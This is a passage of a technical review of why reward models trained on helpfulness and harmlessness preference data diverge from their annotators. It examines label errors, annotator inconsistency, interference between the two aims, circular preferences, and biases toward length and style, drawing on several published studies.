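The finding is least informative about conflict pairs. When one answer was helpful but harmful and the other harmless but unhelpful, Revel and colleagues counted GPT-4 Turbo as preferring the helpful one. They adopted this rule in advance, and GPT-4 Turbo never made the choice itself. If an annotator chose a refusal and the reward model scored a harmful but useful answer higher, the rule automatically counts GPT-4 Turbo as agreeing with the reward model. A reward model that had lost the annotators' preference for harmlessness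 would therefore appear to correct their mistakes. By GPT-4 Turbo's own labels, at most 16% of pairs can be conflicts of this kind, but these pairs determine whether helpfulness or harmlessness has priority. Recalculating the 34% without them would show how much of the finding depends on the rule.

Even outside conflict pairs, the two models may share an error. In a second regression, the reward model was more likely to disagree with the annotator when the rejected answer was eloquent, positive in tone, harmless or a refusal. Wrong labels would produce this pattern, but so would a model that gave these traits a fixed reward even when the annotator had a good reason to reject the answer. Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%, and changes in tone were the only significant cause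 among the traits they examined. Part of the original 26% disagreement therefore probably reflects sensitivity to style, which label errors do not explain.

Some independent evidence supports trusting an AI labeller over a single crowdworker. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 answers from AI assistants. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human rating more closely than individual workers agreed with the average of the others (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers read cases in which o3 and the workers differed, they tended to side with o3, though they had also set up o3 as the judge. But the MultiPref result from Pan and colleagues showed that a label can look wrong to everyone else and still be what the annotator meant.

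### Annotators who disagree with themselves

When annotators disagree with other people, the disagreement alone cannot show whether they made a mistake or hold a different opinion. Checking whether each annotator's own ratings are consistent comes closer to separating the two. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same material differently. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion.

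Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave the same answer to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. One person rated a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 cases to people having no real preference and 14 to people making up a preference on the spot, as when someone gave a neutral answer about the rapper Kanye West 87 points and later 54. These explanations are their own interpretations. Because they selected only cases with large differences, the 44 cases do not show how common such inconsistency is.

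Ghafouri and colleagues' larger analysis uses the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. No prompt appears twice, so they compared each person's ratings within three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two prompts that ask, in different technical words, how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

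To measure inconsistency across the whole dataset, they sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme with at least five prompts, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio well below 1 means the person rates prompts on that theme similarly. When they split the raters at the median, the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

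Finally, they simulated a small annotation project. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, counting any rating above 50 as "harmful". They report that removing the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, however, 17 of the 150 verdicts change when only the consistent half votes, and 11 change when only the inconsistent half does. The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of the two (28 of 150 is 18.7%), in which case removing the inconsistent raters changes only about 11% of verdicts.

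Both figures would be lower on ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts. They aimed to take 84% of them from the middle five of eleven levels of harm, where a modest shift in ratings easily changes a majority. Panels of five also differ by chance. Comparing two random halves of the raters would show how many verdicts change for that reason alone.

A deeper problem with the measure of inconsistency is that ratings within a theme ought to vary, because PluriHarms includes mild and serious requests on the same theme. Someone who rates five hacking prompts of increasing severity at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 is judging carefully, but gets a higher inconsistency ratio than someone who rates all hacking near 85 and all financial questions near 10. Some of the "inconsistent" raters may have looked at each request more closely. This could also partly explain their lower harm ratings,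 since they would give mild requests low scores where others rated everything on the theme as harmful.

The repeated PRISM ratings and the reactor prompts avoid this problem and show that some inconsistency is real. Developers could not easily screen it out, because demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency they measured. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on either dataset, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve one.

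### Random errors and patterned errors

Whether bad labels can change a priority order depends on the kind of error. Suppose annotators truly prefer harmlessness over helpfulness in a share p of conflict pairs, and random slips reverse a fraction e of the labels regardless of which answer they preferred. The labels then show harmlessness winning

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

An error rate of e multiplies the preferred value's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e, so the same value stays ahead as long as e is below one half. At the 25% error rate estimated for HH-RLHF, a true preference of 70 to 30 becomes 60 to 40 in the labels. Because the lead is half as large, a developer needs about four times as many conflict pairs to detect it with the same confidence. In a small dataset, chance could still reverse the order, but more data would correct it.

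A reward model that learned the true preferences despite these errors would choose the harmless answer in 70% of the pairs. It would disagree with a quarter of the labels and favour harmlessness more strongly than they do, with a win rate 10 points higher. Random errors can therefore explain many individual disagreements and some difference in win rates, but not why a model favours helpfulness when a large set of training labels mostly favours harmlessness.

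Random errors can reverse a priority if they affect one principle more than another. This matters for HH-RLHF, where workers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks. Suppose an answer that is one point more harmless wins 88% of harmlessness comparisons, and an answer that is one point more helpful wins 77% of helpfulness comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to margins of 2.0 and 1.2, so a refusal that is one point more harmless and one point less helpful than another answer scores 0.8 higher. If workers make random errors in a quarter of the harmlessness comparisons only, the 88% falls to 69% and the margin of 2.0 falls to 0.8, so the refusal scores 0.4 lower than the other answer. The 63% agreement figure is not broken down by task, so we cannot tell from it whether this happened in HH-RLHF.

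Contradictory labels may also change what a model learns from the rest of the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models rely on irrelevant cues such as text format. If labels on the substance of an answer cancel out, even a weak but consistent link between formatting and preference can predict the labels better than substance does.

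Errors that many annotators make in the same direction do not cancel out. The two reactor prompts received average harm ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so the less alarming wording lowered the ratings of the whole group. If harmless-looking wording led annotators to pick the harmful answer in 30 of the 70 conflict pairs where they would otherwise have chosen the harmless one, the labels would favour helpfulness 60 to 40. A reward model that learned this reversed priority would agree with what the annotators chose but not with what they meant, so comparing the model with its labels would reveal no gap.

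## Second explanation: the two aims interfere inside the model

Even if every label is correct, a reward model may fail to reproduce its annotators' priorities because training on one aim undoes what it learned about the other. When the fuller answer wins a helpfulness pair, training raises the scores of full answers. When a refusal wins a harmlessness pair, training changes the same network and lowers those scores again. If this explanation is right, a model trained on both aims should agree with its annotators less often than two separate models trained on one aim each.

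One way to describe this interference is that the model lacks capacity, which can mean three things. The network may have too few parameters to store both standards, in which case a larger base model would help. It may be large enough but use the same internal features for both aims, so training produces a compromise between them. Or the limit may be the output, because a reward model of any size has to score each answer with a single number.

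### What a single number can express

A toy reward model with one feature shows how the two aims can interfere. The feature is 1 if the answer complies with the request and 0 if it refuses. Annotators prefer the complying answer in 90% of helpfulness pairs and the refusal in 90% of harmlessness pairs, and there are three helpfulness pairs for every harmlessness pair, roughly as in HH-RLHF. Complying then wins 70% of all pairs. If the model can learn only one weight for compliance, training sets it to about 0.85. The model then scores the complying answer higher in every pair, which matches only 10% of the harmlessness labels.

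A second feature, equal to 1 if the request is dangerous, can change the weight on compliance. Training can set this weight to +2.2 for ordinary requests and −2.2 for dangerous ones. The model then gives a 90% preference for complying with ordinary requests and a 90% preference for refusing dangerous ones, as the annotators do. It still has one output, and both aims still use the same compliance feature, but they interfere only if the network can't distinguish the two kinds of request.

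More generally, a score depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so the model can rank answers differently for every prompt. It can express any ranking except a circular one, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Suppose three equal groups of annotators compare three answers to a request for a colleague's email address: advice on finding it, a refusal, and an offer to help contact the colleague through their employer. The first group cares most about the user and ranks the advice first, then the offer, then the refusal. The second cares about privacy but finds a bare refusal curt, so it ranks the offer first, then the refusal, then the advice. The third dislikes compromises and ranks the refusal first, then the advice, then the offer. Each group is consistent, but two-thirds of annotators prefer the advice to the offer, two-thirds prefer the offer to the refusal, and two-thirds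 prefer the refusal to the advice.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show why no scores fit these proportions. In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds preference requires a margin of log 2, or about 0.69, between two scores, so the three margins around the circle would have to add up to 2.08. But the differences between three scores around a circle always add up to zero. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general rule that exact scores exist if and only if the required margins add up to zero around every circle.

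With these proportions, the model fits the data best by giving all three answers the same score. If the proportions around the circle are unequal, the model can reverse one of the annotators' preferences. For example, 80% of annotators might prefer the advice to the offer, 80% the offer to the refusal, and 55% the refusal to the advice. With equally many comparisons of each kind, the best-fitting scores then put the advice 0.69 above the refusal. This implies that 67% would choose the advice over the refusal, when only 45% do.

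A more detailed internal representation does not remove this problem and can make it worse. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable loss has two parts. The part caused by treating different answers as identical shrinks as the representation becomes more detailed. The part caused by circular preferences tends to grow, because distinguishing more answers adds comparisons that no set of scores can fit. In their experiments on synthetic data and on people's preferences among jokes and types of sushi, the total of the two parts was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

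One remedy is to replace the single score for each answer with a list of numbers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a model that does this and computes a preference from two such lists. This model predicted circular preferences better than a Bradley–Terry model built from the same base model, Gemma-2B-it.

Circles probably explain little of the gap on HH-RLHF, though. Its annotators compared only two answers at each turn, and a circle needs at least three. One could still arise across prompts that the model treats as alike, but a dataset can favour harmlessness over helpfulness without containing a circle. The other two meanings of capacity are more promising, and Tanwar and Atanasova tested them directly.

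### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova started from six base models: three sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and three of SmolLM2, a newer family of small models. They trained reward models from each one on the helpfulness pairs, on the harmlessness pairs, and on both, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models. The largest has 1.7 billion parameters. The mixed models were trained on all the harmlessness pairs used for the harmlessness models, so any weakness they have on harmlessness does not come from missing data.

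They tested all 54 models on 25 tasks from three public benchmarks, classing 17 as helpfulness tasks and 8 as harmlessness tasks. In each task, the model has to score the answer the benchmark counts as right above the alternatives. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Task | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both | Trained on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer (should refuse) | 88.7 | 31.2 | 11.2 |
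| Dangerous requests (should refuse) | 95.8 | 41.6 | 0.2 |
| Offensive requests (should refuse) | 99.0 | 87.0 | 18.7 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests (should refuse) | 98.7 | 86.1 | 11.5 |
| XSTest, safe requests with alarming words (should answer) | 5.8 | 63.9 | 91.4 |
| Average of the 17 helpfulness tasks | 43.9 | 50.3 | 51.3 |

Adding the helpfulness pairs lowers the model's score by 57 points on Do Not Answer, a set of 136 requests that an assistant should decline. Tanwar and Atanasova take results like this as evidence that the two aims interfere with each other.

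But the two XSTest rows suggest a different reading. The harmlessness models prefer the refusal almost regardless of whether the request is dangerous, and the helpfulness models almost always prefer the answer. Averaged over the two kinds of request, they score 52% and 51%, barely better than chance, while the mixed models score 75%. Training on both aims taught the mixed models to tell dangerous requests from safe ones, which the models trained on a single aim had not learned to do. The harmlessness models' 88.7% on Do Not Answer is therefore a poor standard for judging the mixed models, since a model that preferred every refusal would score 100%.

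Mixing the data also lowers scores unevenly. The mixed models score only about 1 point below the helpfulness models on the helpfulness tasks, but about 10 points below the harmlessness models on the harmlessness tasks. Interference alone gives no reason to expect one aim to suffer more than the other. The mix of data and the choice of final model might. About three-quarters of the pairs are helpfulness pairs, and Tanwar and Atanasova kept the version of each model with the best validation accuracy, which for a mixed model depends mostly on helpfulness pairs.

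To measure how much a mixed model keeps of what the specialists learned, they define a quantity called retention:

retention = (items that the mixed model and at least one specialist got right) / (items that at least one specialist got right)

Average retention was 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks, which they consider low. However, specialists with opposite preferences lower this number almost automatically. Suppose the helpfulness model is right on 60 of 100 pairs and the harmlessness model is right on the other 40. At least one of them is right on every pair, so a mixed model that copied the helpfulness model perfectly would have a retention of only 0.60. When the specialists disagree this much, retention is close to the mixed model's ordinary accuracy. On Do Not Answer, for example, retention is 0.33 and accuracy is 31.2%.

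Tanwar and Atanasova also found that mixed models are less confident than the specialists. Even when mixed models rank two answers correctly, their scores are closer to zero. Interference would have this effect, but so would learning that full answers are only sometimes right. The toy model's single weight settles on 0.85 instead of 2.2 for the second reason.

### Neurons that both aims use

In the more original part of their study, Tanwar and Atanasova examined neurons inside the models. A neuron here is one of the numbers that each layer of the network computes on the way to its output, and its activation is its value on a given text. For each specialist, they calculated every neuron's average activation on the data for that specialist's aim and selected the 10% of neurons with the highest averages.

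The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%, which is high because the selected neurons are concentrated in the late layers. The mixed models' top neurons overlapped by 60% with those of the helpfulness models and by 50% with those of the harmlessness models.

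The random sets are a weak comparison because both specialists started from the same base model. Some neurons are probably very active on almost any conversation, and these would appear in both specialists' sets even if they had nothing to do with either aim. Comparing the specialists with a model trained on an unrelated preference, such as one for shorter summaries, would show how much of the overlap is specific to helpfulness and harmlessness.

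Next, they switched off neurons in the mixed models by setting their activations to zero. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons switched off | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both aims | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Only in the harmlessness set | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Only in the helpfulness set | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons clearly matter most, although with a 50% overlap there are about twice as many of them as in either of the other groups. But the results for individual tasks suggest that they matter for judging answers in general. The benchmark RewardBench, which supplies 17 of the 25 tasks, consists of pairs of answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. When Tanwar and Atanasova switched off the shared neurons, accuracy moved towards 50% on 16 of those 17 tasks, including tasks where the model had been doing worse than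 chance. On one set of deliberately misleading pairs, it rose from 22% to 36%. The model seems to have become worse at telling answers apart, which would happen whether or not the two aims conflicted.

The same effect explains a finding about the specialists. Switching off the top neurons of the harmlessness models lowered their accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons actively suppress the opposing aim. On XSTest, however, accuracy moved towards 50% in both directions, falling from 98.7% to 71.2% where refusing was right and rising from 5.8% to 32.8% where answering was right. Any damage that weakens a blanket preference for refusals will improve accuracy wherever refusing is wrong.

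### Copying activations from one model to another

Switching neurons off shows that the model depends on them but not what they contribute. To find out what they contribute, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching. They ran a helpfulness model on a prompt and answer and recorded the activations of the shared neurons. Then they ran the mixed model on the same text, replaced its activations for those neurons with the recorded ones, and let it compute the rest of the score as usual. They did the same with activations from a harmlessness model and compared the two effects on accuracy.

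If the shared neurons represent something both aims need in the same form, such as whether an answer is on topic, patching from either specialist should change accuracy in the same direction. If the two specialists use these neurons in incompatible ways, accuracy should change in opposite directions. The researchers scored each comparison +1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for no effect.

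On harmlessness tasks, the average score was −0.5 for the shared neurons and +0.375 for randomly chosen ones. If every patch had some effect, a score of −0.5 would mean that opposite changes outnumbered matching ones by three to one. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 for the shared neurons and +0.09 for the random ones, showing no clear pattern. The scores don't reflect the size of each change, and the eight harmlessness tasks are too closely related to count as independent tests.

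Opposite effects on harmlessness tasks are still evidence that these neurons help determine whether the model scores a refusal above compliance. They are weaker evidence of interference, because the toy model with the danger feature would give the same result. A specialist trained only on its helpfulness pairs would add 2.2 for compliance on every request, and one trained only on its harmlessness pairs would subtract 2.2. Copying these numbers into the mixed model would push its scores in opposite directions, even though the mixed model agrees perfectly with both sets of annotators. To demonstrate interference, a researcher would have to show that the mixed model fails to adjust the shared neurons to the request, or that giving each aim its own neurons improves agreement with the annotators.

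Better evidence for the overlap itself comes from language models that write answers, not reward models. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters, on different sets of preference pairs. They selected the neurons whose activations changed most with training, which avoids counting neurons that are active on everything. They also made a comparison that the reward-model study lacked. The neurons important for safety closely matched those important for helpfulness, but matched those for reasoning or extracting information much less. They found almost the same safety neurons in five training runs with different random seeds.

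When Chen and colleagues copied the shared activations from a helpfulness-trained model into a safety-trained one, the safety-trained model's answers became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect, and both results held for all three base models. Their training method only rescaled activations, so a neuron kept the same role in both versions. Tanwar and Atanasova retrained every parameter, so a copied activation may have had a somewhat different meaning in the model that received it. But Chen and colleagues copied activations between models that had each learned one aim, so their experiment does not show whether training one model on both aims would have gone badly.

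### Whether larger reward models suffer less

If the problem is too few parameters, it should shrink as models grow. Tanwar and Atanasova's results for each base model allow a test of this. One result is accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs, which measures how often a model agrees with the people who labelled the data. The middle column of the table compares the mixed model's accuracy on these pairs with the combined accuracy the two specialists would have if each judged the pairs for its own aim. The last column compares average accuracy on the eight harmlessness tasks.

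| Base model | Agreement with annotators lost by mixing (points) | Mixed model's deficit on harmlessness tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 6.0 | 18.6 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 5.2 | 11.6 |

In SmolLM2, most of the drop in performance from training on both aims disappears by 1.7 billion parameters, which is still small for a reward model. The largest GPT-2 model doesn't follow this pattern, but it also did worse than GPT-2 medium when trained on helpfulness alone, so something other than conflict between the aims was probably limiting it. The 0.4 in the last column combines large differences that nearly cancel out. The largest SmolLM2 mixed model is still 50 points behind the harmlessness model on Do Not Answer, but it is far better at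 recognising requests it should answer.

Bai and colleagues had seen the same trend in 2022 over a much wider range of reward model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained each model on 42,000 pairs and varied the share of harmlessness pairs from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one aim did far worse than chance on the other. When the training data mixed the two, larger models were more accurate on both aims, and their accuracy depended less on the exact proportions.

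In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues kept the data fixed and multiplied the loss on harmlessness pairs by a weight. Raising this weight from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest.

They suggest that a reward model first works out what kind of request it is reading and then scores the answer accordingly, and that larger models are better at the first step. In the toy model, the danger feature does this first step. A separate result supports the idea. Bai and colleagues measured how far a prompt's internal activations lay from those typical of helpfulness prompts, and this distance identified harmlessness prompts more reliably in larger models. They also trained large reward models on both HH-RLHF and comparisons of summaries, and performance did not drop on either. If those models had run out of capacity, adding any new task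 should have hurt their performance.

However, these experiments may make the problem look easier than it is, because a model can often score well on HH-RLHF just by recognising the type of conversation. High accuracy on both subsets therefore does not show that a large model balances help against harm as its annotators would when a single request involves both.

Results from more recent work on model size are mixed, and they do not isolate conflicts between aims. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons from public forums. Larger models were consistently better at spotting deceptive answers, and the largest improved on questions with a definite right answer, but there was no trend on subjective preferences. Weighing helpfulness against harmlessness is arguably closer to a subjective preference than to a factual question, so this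 result is a reason to doubt that size alone will resolve the conflict between them.

*RM-R1* (2025) notes that in two families of single-score reward models, InternLM2 and Skywork, versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperform those with 20 or 27 billion. The paper's own reward models, which write out their reasoning before judging, improved steadily as their size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

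*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train assistants. In a fit to 16 combinations of assistant and judge, doubling the size of a judge that gives verdicts without written reasoning raised the assistant's rating by 136 Elo points, enough to win about 69% of comparisons. Larger judges therefore seem to produce better assistants overall, but an overall rating can rise while the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness stays wrong.

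Buyl and colleagues trained reward models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on only the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF, so a clash between the two datasets also cannot explain why these models ranked principles differently from the annotators. The narrower principles within the harmlessness data might still have interfered with one another.

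## Third explanation: surface features stand in for values

Length, formatting and tone are surface features, which correlate with the answers annotators chose but aren't what the annotators valued. Suppose a reward model gives extra points to long answers. Refusals tend to be short and answers that comply tend to be long, so when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, the extra points usually go to the helpful answer. The model then appears to put helpfulness first, although it has only learned to favour long answers. This explanation could also apply to the models that Buyl and colleagues trained on harmlessness pairs alone.

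Refusals can be much shorter than the answers in preference data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a study of how language models retain safety behaviour, examined 998 refusals that ran from 6 to 95 words. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular collection of preference pairs whose answers average 527 tokens, or several hundred words of ordinary prose.

### How a length bonus reverses a conflict

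Suppose the annotators in the earlier example, the request for a former colleague's email address, give harmlessness and helpfulness equal weight. A reward model learns both weights exactly but adds 0.01 points per word.

| | Refusal (20 words) | Email advice (220 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 3 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2 |
| Total from the two principles | 3 | 2 |
| Length bonus | 0.2 | 2.2 |
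| Reward model's score | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The refusal leads by 1 point on the principles alone, so 73% of annotators would choose it. With the length bonus it trails by 1 point, so the model predicts that only 27% would. Padding the refusal to 170 words without adding anything useful would put it ahead again, by 0.5 points. The model's weights on harmlessness and helpfulness are correct throughout.

A model can learn a bonus for length from good labels, because its estimate of helpfulness is imperfect and length is easy to detect. If the longer answer wins 65% of pairs that otherwise look alike to the model, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model adds log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, to the longer answer's score. This is reasonable for helpfulness pairs, but it does harm when the model applies the same bonus to conflict pairs, where one answer is longer because it complies with a request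 that the other refuses.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing earlier measurements, reports that scores from an uncorrected reward model rise with length only up to roughly 100 tokens and then level off. Most refusals are shorter than that, so a length bias could strongly favour a full answer over a refusal while making little difference between two full answers.

Some evidence suggests that reward models trained on HH-RLHF favour longer answers. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 outputs with such a model and found a strong correlation between score and length. But longer answers may also have contained more of what the annotators wanted. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to change the length of an answer without changing its content.

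### Changing the style and keeping the content

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it with more of one feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any changes GPT-4o habitually makes when rewriting should appear in both. They made 100 pairs per feature and collected three human judgements on each pair. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs.

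The reward models chose a different answer from the human majority in 39.4% of pairs on average. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this miscalibration, although it counts differing choices rather than inaccurate probabilities. They also found that the features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and a clear positive correlation with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

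Even a perfect reward model can be expected to exaggerate some preferences. If 65% of people prefer lists, the best-fitting model gives a list about 0.62 extra points. When two answers differ in nothing else, the one with the list then scores higher every time, rather than 65% of the time. The models chose the version with more list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but this isn't alarming, especially since people chose it about as often.

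Exaggeration of human preferences does not explain the results for length and jargon. People chose the padded answer in 33.7% of pairs, and the models chose it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. If the models had exaggerated the human preference, they would have chosen these answers less often than people did, but their rates were about 26 points higher. On jargon, the models also disagreed with the majority in more than half of the pairs. Random choices at these two rates would disagree in about 49% of pairs, so the models' scores contained essentially no information about which jargon-heavy answers people liked.

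The human annotators agreed with each other less than their majority votes suggest. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3 in their agreement rate. The rate for length was 71.9%, so only about 16% of the verdicts were unanimous. Three people choosing at random would get between 71% and 75%, depending on how often they called a tie. The overall preference against padding is still clear, at about three standard errors below an even split, but no model could be expected to match the majority pair by pair.

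Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three raters were the paper's authors, who had picked scientific questions because a vague answer would be a clear flaw. Jargon is the most convincing case because its raters came from outside, agreed with each other somewhat more than chance, and differed widely from the models.

None of the five features involves refusing a request. The experiment therefore supports the first step of the explanation, that reward models reward some styles more than people do, but does not show how much this changes the outcome of conflict pairs.

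### Whose labels the models had learned

The 39.4% compares a reward model with new raters, not with the people who labelled its training data. To find where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time, and the equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. They describe these as the preferences of human annotators.

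Most of the labels are not human, however. Liu and colleagues list the sources of the collection, of which Bharadwaj and colleagues used a slightly later version:

| Source | Pairs | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM, an earlier reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |

Only 17% of the pairs have human labels. Some of these are in WildGuardMix, where the labels mark each prompt as harmful or benign and each answer as a refusal or as compliance. Liu and colleagues used these labels, rather than human comparisons of the answers, to pick the winner: the refusal if the prompt is harmful, and the compliant answer if it is benign. People rated the quality of the answers only in HelpSteer2, which makes up 9% of the collection.

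The preference for lists in the training labels may therefore come largely from ArmoRM. If so, the reward models may have reproduced their labels faithfully, and the gap between model and people arose earlier, when an AI system replaced the human annotators. AI labellers can add their own biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three AI judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to choose between the answers. The judges picked the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people picked it about half the time.

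The training labels do not explain the length bias so easily, because length's correlation with them was close to its correlation with the new raters' choices. Either training amplified a weak pattern or the base models already favoured padding. This evidence is only suggestive, because length in ordinary pairs varies with many other things.

### What reward models fall back on for unseen pairs

Verhoeven and colleagues used the PRISM and Community datasets. People labelled the pairs in both, and some of the pairs include refusals. The researchers compared models that had trained on a pair with models that had not. They defined the pair's counterfactual memorisation as the difference between the two groups' average probabilities for the human choice.

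Suppose a user chose a refusal. If the 20 models that trained on this pair give the refusal a 90% chance on average, and the 5 that did not give it 40%, the memorisation is the difference, 0.5. The models then fit this label only because they trained on it, since what they learned from the other pairs leads them to favour the response the user rejected.

Verhoeven and colleagues then described every answer by 84 features, including its length, its tone and whether it complied with the request. A small neural network used these features, along with information about the users and conversations, to predict each pair's memorisation. The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs.

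Three patterns emerged:

- **Easy pairs:** The models fitted a training pair best when the user had rated one answer far above the other, but on unseen pairs they could hardly tell such clear cases from close ones. In PRISM this is partly built in, because the loss included the difference in ratings. Community's loss had no such term, and the pattern appeared there too, using preference gaps estimated from prompts that several users had answered.
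- **Which AI wrote the answer:** PRISM contains answers from 21 language models, and the writer's identity was the strongest predictor of all. The reward models never saw the names, so they must have picked up each writer's style.
- **Length and compliance:** Both mattered more for unseen pairs than for training pairs. In PRISM, the influence of length and complexity was more than twice as large on unseen pairs.

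The explanation predicts the third pattern, that reward models use length and compliance as a default and memorise the exceptions. In PRISM, the pairs that the models memorised most were typically ones where the user had chosen a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. The length effect was less consistent in Community, where one language model wrote all the answers.

There is less evidence about refusals. Only 1.65% of PRISM's 57,900 pairs, about 950, compare an answer that refuses with one that does not. In Community the share is 0.01% of 137,000, or about 14 pairs, so the finding depends on PRISM. When PRISM users had chosen the refusal, the models did worse on both training pairs and unseen pairs. The extra memorisation for outright refusals was small, about a fifth of that for disclaimers or for remarks by the assistant about its own behaviour. By contrast, the two answers differed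 in whether they fully complied in 35% of pairs. Most of those pairs must compare a complete answer with a partial one, which is closer to a difference in helpfulness than to a conflict with harmlessness.

Compliance mattered even though the analysis included length as a separate feature. This suggests the models did not favour compliant answers merely because they were longer, although Shapley values can divide credit between correlated features somewhat arbitrarily. Compliance also shows how hard it is to say what counts as a surface feature. A model can often detect compliance from an answer's first few words, without understanding the request, but whether to comply is also the decision the annotators faced. A model that rewards compliance regardless of the request is using a shortcut that amounts to putting helpfulness first.

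These reward models probably memorised more of their training data than ordinary ones do. Verhoeven and colleagues trained them for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was highest after the first pass and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. Their results are also correlational, so they do not prove that changing an answer's length or compliance would change its score.

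### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years and have tried to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this has worked in five public reward models: an older one from OpenAssistant and four near the top of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Three of those four come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose labels again mix human and AI judgements.

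The length test used school-level maths problems, where an answer can be made much longer and stay correct. Each problem had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). A model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but it usually scored the correct answer higher when it was padded. Several of the newer models were biased against length, and padding a correct answer made them more likely to score the incorrect one higher.

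Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. In conflict pairs, a penalty on length would favour refusals. If the model in the email example subtracted 0.01 points per word instead of adding them, the refusal's lead would grow from 1 point to 3. The model would also prefer the refusal on requests where annotators preferred the longer, helpful answer by less than 2 points. Surface features can therefore shift priorities in either direction, and the claim that reward models favour helpfulness because they favour length does not hold for all current models.

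The remaining length effect also looks weak in ordinary use. When the five models scored 64 answers to the same everyday request, the absolute correlation between score and length averaged only 0.10. An effect this small could still matter when a 20-word refusal is compared with a 300-word answer, but the 64 answers were probably much closer in length than that.

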